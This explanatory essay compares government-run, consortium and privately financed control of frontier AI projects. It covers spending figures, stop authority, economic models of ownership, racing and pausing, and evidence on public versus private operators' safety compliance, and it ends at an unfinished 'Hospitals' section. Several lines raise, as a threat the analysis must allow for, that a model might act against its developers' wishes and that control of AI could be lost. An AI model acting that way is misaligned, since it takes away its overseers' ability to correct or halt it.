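# Public, consortium and private control of frontier AI megaprojects, and what each means for safety oversight

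## Who can control a frontier AI project, and who can stop it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI in the United States, and firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Their work has grown into megaprojects, which cost billions of dollars, take years and involve many organisations. The federal government controlled the best-known American megaprojects of the last century, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a similar programme to reach AGI, and governments are now debating whether to regulate the AI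 companies, buy stakes in them, work with them or run their own projects.

A frontier model might help someone build a weapon, or act against its developers' wishes. If a test reveals such a danger, someone has to be able to change, slow or halt the work. Who can do so depends on who owns, funds, directs and oversees the project.

### The scale of the work

A few American companies buy most of the hardware. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the 2024 level. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted over $210 billion in the third quarter alone and thought a trillion dollars likely for 2027. Not all of this goes into AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion that quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, whose servers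 also handle plenty of non-AI work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of the industry, has a narrower measure. Its *AI data centers* puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Epoch AI added up data-centre construction, its own estimate for networking equipment, and firms' spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. The figure is approximate because that last item may include some ordinary office computers, or may miss AI spending if firms have cut back on other computers.

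The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Some writers give 0.8% for Apollo because they count all of NASA's spending. On either figure, the AI build-out now takes a larger share of the American economy than either state programme did at its peak.

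However, the 1.4% covers a whole industry, while the Manhattan Project was a single project under one command. Its peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $122 billion a year in today's economy, according to Berg and Ho's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Excluding salaries, OpenAI is therefore at about two-fifths of the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, and Anthropic at about a third.

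In November 2026 the largest AI data centre by power capacity was Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. It could draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin of more than twice that size by 2028. Chinese projects are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

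Berg and Ho describe an "AI Manhattan Project" as one that the US government starts, that pools the computing power of private companies, and that receives investment at a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. Private companies have since reached that level of investment on their own. A state project would add the pooling, which Berg and Ho estimate would give the largest project four to five times the computing power it would otherwise have, and it would put different people in charge.

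### Forms of control, and the four things they bundle

Control is the power to make the main decisions on development and release, and it takes three broad forms. In a government-run project, a state body makes those decisions, whoever does the work. In a consortium, several firms or states pool money and share decisions, as European states do at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. In a privately financed project, companies and their investors pay for and direct the work, with or without a public regulator. Self-regulation, where the body that runs a project also judges whether it is safe, can occur under all three.

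The labels "public", "consortium" and "private" leave out a good deal, because different bodies can own, finance, run and oversee the same project. The government owns most US national laboratories, and companies or universities run them under contract. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, the Department of Energy owns the laboratory and Congress funds it. Triad National Security, a company formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M system and the research organisation Battelle to run the laboratory, employs the staff and directs the daily work. The department supervises Triad, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress set up outside the department in 1988, reviews safety. The board can make recommendations but cannot order the laboratory to stop.

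Oversight can disappear even when a project has a contractor and public funding. During the Second World War, the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract and Congress paid for the Manhattan Project. But General Leslie Groves, who managed the project, later wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. Congressional leaders gave the project what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 and "remained completely in the dark", in the words of the Congressional Research Service. The project cost $2.2 billion against an original estimate of about $148 million.

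According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI arm. Five American companies owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025. In principle, a chip owner could cut off a customer whose model looked dangerous, but it would lose the rent and would probably know little about the customer's safety tests.

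| Project | Owner of the hardware | Who pays | Day-to-day command | Outside oversight | Form of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Parent company | Parent company and its investors | Company management | EU and US state law; no dedicated US federal regulator | Privately financed |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Mostly cloud companies | Investors and customers | Company management | EU and US state law; no dedicated US federal regulator | Privately financed |
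| Stargate (US data centres for OpenAI) | Venture partners and site developers | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and lenders | Partners build and run the sites; OpenAI decides on the models | Local permits for the sites; EU and US state law for the models | Privately financed, with pooled money |
| Genesis Mission (US programme for AI in science) | Department of Energy and partner companies | Congress and partner companies | Department of Energy and its laboratory contractors | White House and Congress | Government-run |
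| EU AI gigafactories (planned) | Public-private consortia | Private investors, the EU and member states | The consortium at each site | EU and national authorities | Consortium |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek | The companies and cloud providers | Company revenue; private and some state-linked investors | Company management | State regulators, who vet public chatbots before launch | Privately financed, under a strong regulator |

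Stargate resembles a consortium in that several firms pool money and share decisions about buildings and power, but OpenAI alone decides what to train and when to release it. Control will be divided similarly at the public gigafactories, where a consortium will run each computing centre and the developers who rent time there will control their own models. The state's share of computing power has also shrunk, as industry's share in Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

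### Stopping, and checking from outside

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt or delay work on safety grounds. An engineer has it if a launch requires their signature, but not if they can only write a warning memo. Independent oversight is review by people whose budget, career and chain of command do not depend on the project's schedule. Either can exist without the other. The safety board that reviews Los Alamos is independent but cannot stop work there, while the head of an AI company can stop a release at once but is not independent, because they have to explain the delay to investors.

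In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay in the defence journal *War on the Rocks*, Gibbons (2026) likens company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to the US president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Each is a single person whose decision could end up harming millions. Some other nuclear-armed states require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. The parallel is loose, since a company's board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive, and Gibbons accepts that the harm from a model comes later, through people who misuse it. But the comparison does highlight that the authority to stop is concentrated in someone who has strong reasons to continue.

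Many of the reasons not to pause for safety are financial, because a company that paused would still owe the money it had committed to spend. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, and Google had committed to $924 billion in future purchases.

The power to stop one project also does nothing to stop its rivals. Even conscientious managers, in a company or a ministry, can be drawn into racing, which means cutting safety effort for fear that a rival will finish first. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore argue for an "Off Switch": the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, on demand. They compare a US national project with "light-touch" private development much like today's, and rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both.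 They think a national project would handle misuse better, because it could put safeguards in place centrally and keep dangerous models from spreading, but would carry a greater risk of war. These ratings are their own judgement, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards a global halt as the safest course. They also list as unsolved how a national project would recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous. A state takeover would not solve this problem, which companies face too.

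### Five questions for every case

The answers to five questions determine whether a safety concern can change the work under a given structure. The questions apply equally to a rocket launch, a reactor and a model release.

1. Who raised the concern? Insiders usually know first and have most to lose by speaking. An inspector or an outside critic is freer to speak and often learns too late.
2. Who had the power to stop? This is the person or body with stop authority in practice, which the organisation chart may not show.
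3. Did that person also answer for the schedule? If so, every safety decision was also a decision about that person's own deadline.
4. Was the work unchanged, redirected, delayed or stopped? Redirected work continues with a different design, material or purpose; stopped work ends for good.
5. What forced the outcome? It may have been the concern itself, but it may also have been an accident, a court, a budget cut, a rival or a change of government.

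Suppose that testers at an AI company find, a week before a launch, that a model gives real help in making a pathogen. They report to the chief executive, who can stop the launch but has an interest in going ahead, having promised it to investors. The company adds a filter and launches a month late. If the chief executive acted on the test result alone, the company's internal oversight worked, at least under that chief executive. If the company acted only after a newspaper printed the result, press coverage forced the change, and the company might have launched on time if nobody had leaked. Knowing what forced the outcome matters most when a project is cancelled, because managers may cite safety for a decision they made for financial reasons.

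### What history can and cannot show

Prevented accidents leave few records. An explosion leads to a commission, hearings and a long report, while a launch that an inspector held back for a week may leave only a line in a log. A collection of famous cases will therefore include too many failures and too few successful stops, which makes most control structures look worse than they were. This bias probably affects public and private projects differently. Public agencies often have to publish their investigations and companies often do not, which would make a government body look more accident-prone than a firm with the same record. But a state project as secret as the wartime Manhattan Project could hide near misses that a listed company would have to disclose. Industry-wide statistics correct for some of this bias because they also count uneventful years.

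The other difficulty is that AI is a general-purpose commercial product. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal energy research and found two differences that also apply to AI. The older projects each had a single clear goal, and the government was their customer. The Manhattan Project had fulfilled its mission once the bomb had been used and Japan had surrendered, but AI developers have no comparable end point. OpenAI serves around a billion users, and in 2025 roughly half of its computing power went to running products for them, according to Epoch AI. Halting a model already on sale cuts off revenue and breaks services that people and firms rely on, whereas halting Apollo would have affected only one customer.

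AI is also harder for a state to keep to itself than the bomb was. Poneman (2024), a former US deputy secretary of energy, grants in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that AGI might reshape world security as much as the bomb did, but argues that governments have already lost the chance to monopolise it. The most important decision for safety may therefore often be whether to release a model, which thousands of strangers can then use as they choose, rather than whether to use a weapon the government holds, as it was with the bomb. In this respect AI resembles airliners and nuclear power stations, which private firms sell to paying customers under public regulators, more closely than it resembles the Manhattan Project, though a model can reach far more people in its first week than an airliner can.

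## What economic models predict about ownership, competition and safety

A regulator can require an AI company to run a particular test, but it cannot easily require the staff to look hard for dangers that nobody has listed. Whoever controls the company decides how hard they look. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a similar limit on what contracts can require, to work out when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a private firm. Other economists have modelled races between AI developers, in which safety depends on rivals as well as owners.

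### What an owner gains by cutting corners

Hart and colleagues call a contract incomplete when it cannot cover every situation that may arise. The owner of the facility then decides whatever the contract leaves open. If the contract were complete, ownership would make no difference, because a government could get the same service from an employee as from a contractor.

In the model, one manager runs a facility for the government, either as the facility's private owner or as a public employee. The manager can put effort into cutting costs and into improving quality. Cost cuts damage quality without breaching the contract. The main example is a prison, where the operator might hire cheaper guards. The government and the manager can both see the damage, but neither could prove it in court. When a change needs both sides to agree, they split the gain equally.

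A private owner can cut costs without approval, and keeps the whole saving while the government bears the loss of quality. The owner profits from an improvement only if the government agrees to a higher price, so the owner gets half its value. A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change. Because the government cares about quality, the manager gains from a cost cut only if it saves more than the lost quality is worth. Even then the manager gets at most half of the net gain, and less if the government could replace the manager and still carry out the idea.

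Let x be the effort spent on cutting costs and y the effort spent on improving quality. Cutting costs saves c(x) but lowers quality by b(x), and improving quality raises it by q(y). The share of the gain that the government cannot get without this manager is λ, between 0 and 1. A prime marks the gain from one more unit of effort. Since a unit of effort costs 1, managers add effort until the last unit brings them 1.

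| | Cutting costs | Improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(x) − b′(x) = 1 | q′(y) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(x) = 1 | ½ q′(y) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2) [c′(x) − b′(x)] = 1 | (λ/2) q′(y) = 1 |

The private owner ignores the damage b when deciding how much to cut costs, and so always cuts too much. The public manager takes the damage into account but receives a smaller share of every gain, and so does too little cost cutting and too little quality improvement. In the model, private provision is therefore always cheaper than public provision, but its quality can be higher or lower.

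In an example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars, a government wants a laboratory to build and test AI models. Effort x saves 8√x, effort y adds quality worth 8√y, and λ is one half. In the first case, each dollar saved destroys 25 cents' worth of safety that the contract does not mention, and in the second, 75 cents' worth.

| Invented example | Saved | Quality lost | Quality added | Cost of effort | Net gain |
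|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents lost per dollar: private | 32 | 8 | 16 | 20 | **20** |
| 25 cents lost per dollar: public | 6 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.6 | **10.9** |
| 75 cents lost per dollar: private | 32 | 24 | 16 | 20 | **4** |
| 75 cents lost per dollar: public | 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 1.1 | **7.4** |

The private owner saves 32 in both cases because the extra damage falls on someone else, while the public manager cuts less as the damage grows. With these numbers, public control becomes better than private control once each dollar saved destroys more than about 63 cents of quality. A perfect contract would have produced 25 in the first case and 17 in the second, more than either owner achieves.

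Hart and colleagues favour private production of weapons, where new ideas matter a lot and the government can specify how a weapon must perform. They favour public control of armed forces because a government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason. If a private company owned the nuclear weapons, the government would have to wait for a breach of contract, which might come too late. Frontier AI partly resembles both cases. New ideas matter as much as they do in weapons design, but nobody can yet write a specification that guarantees a model is safe, and a company with a powerful enough model might be as hard to discipline as a private army.

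Governments do not buy most frontier AI, but the argument still applies, because in the model a regulation is another incomplete contract. Competition could in principle make regulation unnecessary. If customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers, a private firm loses money by cutting quality, so it chooses the level that is best for society. People who use an AI model can judge the code it writes, but they cannot easily judge whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen, and most of the victims would not be customers.

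The case for public control also assumes that officials want what society wants. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption and find that a corrupt politician privatises too much, because a company will pay a larger bribe for a contract than a manager will for an insecure job. But a politician who wants the votes of public employees privatises too little.

### Racing between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because safety slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

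Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, the teams differ little in capability, so skimping on safety can decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own, under each of three assumptions about what the teams know.

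| What each team knows | Safety level, up to a maximum of 1 | Probability of disaster when μ is low |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (en) | 1 − μ / (en) |
| Its own capability, x | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − μn / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e for the leader, whose lead over the second team is Δ | 1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] |

At higher μ, some teams reach full safety and the formulas change. In the first row, the risk falls to zero once μ reaches en. In the second row, the risk becomes (en − e + 1)ⁿ / [(n + 1)μⁿ] once μ passes en − e + 1. In the third row, the formula gains the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)μⁿ] once μ passes e.

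The value Δ/e comes from the case in which two teams know each other's capability. If the leader sets its safety level at s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety lower by more than the lead, Δ, which gives it a payoff just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). It gives up when s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s can be no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level at which the second team cannot profitably overtake it.

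Now suppose that enmity is 0.5 (these numbers are also invented). With a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.1, but its expected payoff would be no higher than the 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the second team would choose one just under 0.4 and win, because that is worth more than the 0.25 it would get by letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it chooses full safety.

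These are the average risks over all possible capabilities, calculated from the formulas with μ = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk of disaster, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (high μ), adding teams can lower the risk. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

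The paper's most surprising result is that ignorance is safest in every column. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that learning about rivals gives states less reason to cut safety if they discover they are far apart, and more if they discover they are close. The leads of 0.4 and 0.1 in the example follow the same pattern.

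### A project without rivals

In the racing model, a team's only reason to skimp on safety is to improve its place in the race, so a lone team would choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their assumptions, and it is the strongest theoretical argument for merging AI companies into one project. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, states explicitly that in a similar model a single developer would be more careful than several. A state monopoly might still fall short of full safety for at least three reasons.

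A national monopoly can still have a foreign rival. Suppose that two American companies are 0.1 apart with an enmity of 0.5, while a foreign project trails the leader by 0.4 with an enmity of 1. The leader has to hold off both, so it sets its safety level at the lower of 0.1/0.5 and 0.4/1, which is 0.2. If the American companies merge, the safety level rises to 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Pooled computing power might lengthen the lead, but a state project might also make the foreign state more hostile, which would lower the safety level. The researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask whether centralising Western AI development in a single project would ease or worsen the race with China. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they could not accept falling behind.

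Political deadlines can push a project to take safety risks, just as a rival can. The racing model leaves out the penalty for finishing late, but each month of delay hurts a minister who has promised a result before an election. NASA had no American competitor in human spaceflight when it launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings from engineers at the company that built the shuttle's boosters.

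A monopoly may also lack an outside critic. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The project calculated a slightly lower chance and continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. In an early hydrogen bomb test, the designers misjudged one lithium isotope, and the bomb released two and a half times the energy they had calculated. With several competing developers, a sceptical scientist can at least take such doubts to another laboratory.

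### One project or several

In more recent models, rivalry adds risk, but the models differ on what happens as the number of rivals grows. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player determines the risk for everyone. All players end up equally reckless, because being more careful than the most reckless rival loses ground without reducing the risk. Risk is highest with two rivals, as long as they value winning less than avoiding a catastrophe. With more players, slightly loosening safety is less likely to decide who wins, so each player has less reason to do it.

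Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite result by assuming instead that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number, all firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Polborn worked on both models, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on their assumptions.

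Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a government project. If it put safety ahead of speed, it could make private rivals more cautious, and in some conditions society would gain. But they assume that the government project would prioritize safety, and one under the pressures described above might not.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares racing with coordination in a model of three laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Laboratories that race spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule binds all three and maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and run a 6% risk. A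 single owner of all three would also maximise their joint payoff, but would still ignore harm to everyone else.

The advantage of coordination shrinks when delay is limited. If the coordinated laboratories may finish at most 12 months late, perhaps because a foreign rival is a year behind, the lowest risk they choose is 47%. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces risk even less. Its two rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the risk is 57%.

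Laboratories can coordinate without merging. Gan calculates that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace, though in practice foreign rivals would read the findings too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead a firm to release a model too early in order to be first, or to hold back and learn from the mistakes of a rival that goes ahead.

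### When a pause lowers the total risk

Control over a project matters for safety only if stopping helps, and in some conditions stopping does not help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one developer using the same 18 months and 75% risk, which come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. State hazard, the danger of operating the current model, builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model. Safety research reduces both for all later models. A pause in capability research stops the step hazard but not the state hazard.

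Suppose that the developer resumes exactly the path it left. The value of a month's pause is then

value = m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A 75% risk corresponds to H = 1.386.

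At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of hazard. A 12-month pause cuts total hazard to 0.511, a 40% risk. Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce that 40%, so the figure is an input to the model rather than a finding. If the developer also moves its computing power from capabilities work to safety research during the pause, the risk falls to 15%.

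A month of pausing becomes less valuable as development goes on, and after month 15.9 an ordinary pause adds risk. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. Delaying the pause can still reduce risk if stronger models make better safety researchers and early knowledge goes out of date. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive and that half of early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin a year's pause is month 9.2. The risk is then 27%, compared with 30% if the pause begins immediately.

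If safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down by holding capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer with each dangerous model. A full pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. A full pause that starts in month 12.8 or later raises the risk, and an early one might too if very fast progress is more dangerous than Gan assumes.

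The calculation is the same for a public or a private developer, and it assumes that the developer obeys the rule. It is still relevant to stop authority, because an organisation that waits until a model has proved dangerous may stop too late to help. It therefore matters whether the person in charge can stop on early and uncertain evidence. A government also cannot promise both a tight monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than a year unless safety research is productive enough. In Gan's scenario, safety research must be at least 57% as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured how productive it really is.

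### The assumptions that decide the answer

These models are useful mainly because they show which facts would change the conclusion. In the first model, public control is better than private control if cost-cutting does serious damage that contracts don't prevent and if officials care about that damage. In the racing models, one project is better than several if it has no foreign rival and would lose nothing else by being late. A pause helps if safety research works and enough of the danger still lies ahead.

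The model's numbers are weaker evidence than the direction of its results. When Gan starts the racing model from a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4%, but the benefit is much smaller. Below a starting risk of about 12%, the model cannot reproduce laboratories that race with half their computing power. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though those figures do not assume a full-speed race.

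Experiments can test some of the behaviour that the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports the idea that people cut safety to catch up, though the players did not answer to shareholders or voters. Evidence on whether officials protect safety as faithfully as Hart and colleagues first assume comes from what public and private managers have done when safety conflicted with the schedule.

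## Statistical comparisons of public and private operators

Where public bodies and private firms do the same job under the same rules, researchers can check whether officials protect quality better than profit-seeking owners do. The United States has public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities, and regulators keep records on all of them.

### Breaches of environmental law

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, examined compliance with two American laws. For the Clean Air Act, which limits pollution from large sources, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, which limits contaminants and requires utilities to test their water and report the results, they studied the 4,277 utilities serving at least 10,000 people,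 from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of these utilities.

Konisky and Teodoro used regression to separate the effect of ownership from that of other factors, including a facility's size, its past violations, its state, and the poverty and unemployment around it. Public facilities broke the rules more often on all four measures:

| Type of violation | Extra violations at public facilities | Difference relative to the average |
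|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, any breach during the year | about 1 percentage point | 9% |
| Clean Air Act, serious or persistent breach | about 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Drinking water, health (excess contaminants or missing treatment) | 0.02 a year per utility | 14% |
| Drinking water, monitoring (late or missing tests and reports) | 0.18 a year per utility | 29% |

The gaps between public and private operators are small in absolute terms, since about 89% of the power plants and hospitals complied in a typical year. The monitoring gap is probably the best indicator of management quality, because a polluted river can cause a health violation even at a well-run utility, while a missed test is almost always the staff's fault. Missed tests are also the closest match to an AI developer skipping a required safety test.

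Among facilities that broke the Clean Air Act, public ones were about 20% less likely to be fined. They were also slightly less likely to receive any sanction, and public water utilities were slightly less likely to face formal enforcement, but neither difference was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still count the water result as evidence of leniency, because their data cover nearly every large utility rather than a sample. The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public operators is weaker than the evidence that public operators commit more violations.

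### Why regulators have less leverage over public bodies

Konisky and Teodoro explain both results by how hard it is for each side to act. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers. The manager of a public utility has to persuade elected officials to raise prices or taxes, so obeying the rule is politically harder.

Public bodies also have less to lose from breaking the rule. A fine on a city's water department falls on the residents the regulator is trying to protect, and closing the department would leave them without water. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of court decisions over the Tellico Dam, which conflicted with the Endangered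 Species Act, and then obtained an exemption from Congress. A regulator that expects the legislature to overrule it has little reason to enforce the rule.

The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal anticipated this in 1977, writing that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". The statistics fit that explanation but do not test it directly, because they record violations and penalties, not regulators' reasons. Konisky warned against drawing simple conclusions from the study, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

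If the explanation is right, it weakens the case for a government-run AI project with an outside regulator. An army or intelligence service that relied on the project's models would resist any order to halt them, and the regulator could not credibly threaten to close the project. The Atomic Energy Commission judged the safety of its own weapons laboratories, with no outside regulator. But a private company can become just as hard to punish once the government depends on it. Enforcement depends on whether the regulator can do without the operator, and a state can usually replace one of several competing firms more easily than its only AI project.

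### The selection problem

Comparisons of public and private operators have a selection problem, because ownership is not assigned at random. Governments often run the services that private firms do not want, and investors choose which facilities to buy, so public and private operators may differ before either makes a decision about safety.

Suppose that two hospitals are equally good, and at each one 10% of patients with severe cases and 1% of patients with mild cases die. The public hospital treats 800 severe and 200 mild cases, so 82 patients die. The private hospital treats 200 severe and 800 mild cases, so 28 die. The public hospital looks almost three times as deadly, although any patient would have the same chance of survival at either.

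*Comparing public and private hospitals in China* covers more than 360 hospitals in Guangdong province. Death rates were higher in government-owned hospitals, which treated more severe cases, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for case severity and hospital characteristics.

Statistical adjustment can account only for differences that someone has recorded. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for local poverty, for example, but had no direct measure of the condition of each utility's pipes, and some public utilities may have inherited systems that no private company would buy. The 29% gap in monitoring is harder to explain by the condition of the pipes, because old pipes do not stop a utility from filing reports, though a poor town may have fewer staff to file them.

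### American reactors before and after their sale

Researchers can avoid part of the selection problem by following the same facilities through a change of owner. From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs. The independent companies sold power at market prices, so they kept the profit from every extra hour of operation and lost money whenever a reactor stood idle. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

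*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any trend that affected the whole industry. It assumes that safety would have changed by the same amount in both groups if no reactors had been sold.

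The study compares two kinds of mostly private ownership. The sellers were largely investor-owned utilities, and the sales changed how the owner earned its money. Benson (2019) notes in *Unbundling the Atom* that some government-owned utilities were in the group that kept their reactors. But the comparison cannot show what would happen if a government sold a reactor or took one over.

Hausman measured unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation doses. All four improved at the sold reactors relative to the others. Hausman describes the estimated sizes as noisy because unsafe events are rare, so the direction of the results is more reliable than any single figure. The sold reactors also produced more electricity. Economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who studied the same sales, estimated the increase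 at about 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

Hausman's explanation is that faults lead to shutdowns, which cost an independent owner a lot of money. Benson reports Davis and Wolfram's estimate that the extra output was worth about $2.5 billion and that higher operating and capital costs offset only 14% of that. An owner with that much to gain from continuous operation has good reason to maintain its equipment.

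Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research. The estimated effect on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. The evidence from both sides shows no detectable harm to routine safety from the sales, but it is uncertain whether they improved it.

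Benson extended the analysis to nearly all the world's reactors and found clear gains in reliability from market reform only in the United States and Canada. In the early 1990s, researchers had credited France's better record to its standard reactor designs and its single national power company, which could pass lessons from one site to another. Between 2009 and 2018, however, French reactors were available 73% of the time and American ones 92%. These figures measure reliability, which can conflict with safety if an owner keeps running a reactor that needs repair.

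Hausman thinks the American result depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant. The law limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe, so their incentive to prevent one is too weak. An owner about to close a plant may also skip repairs. An AI company also loses money when its service goes down, but the United States has no dedicated federal regulator that could take a dangerous model offline.

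### Hospitals

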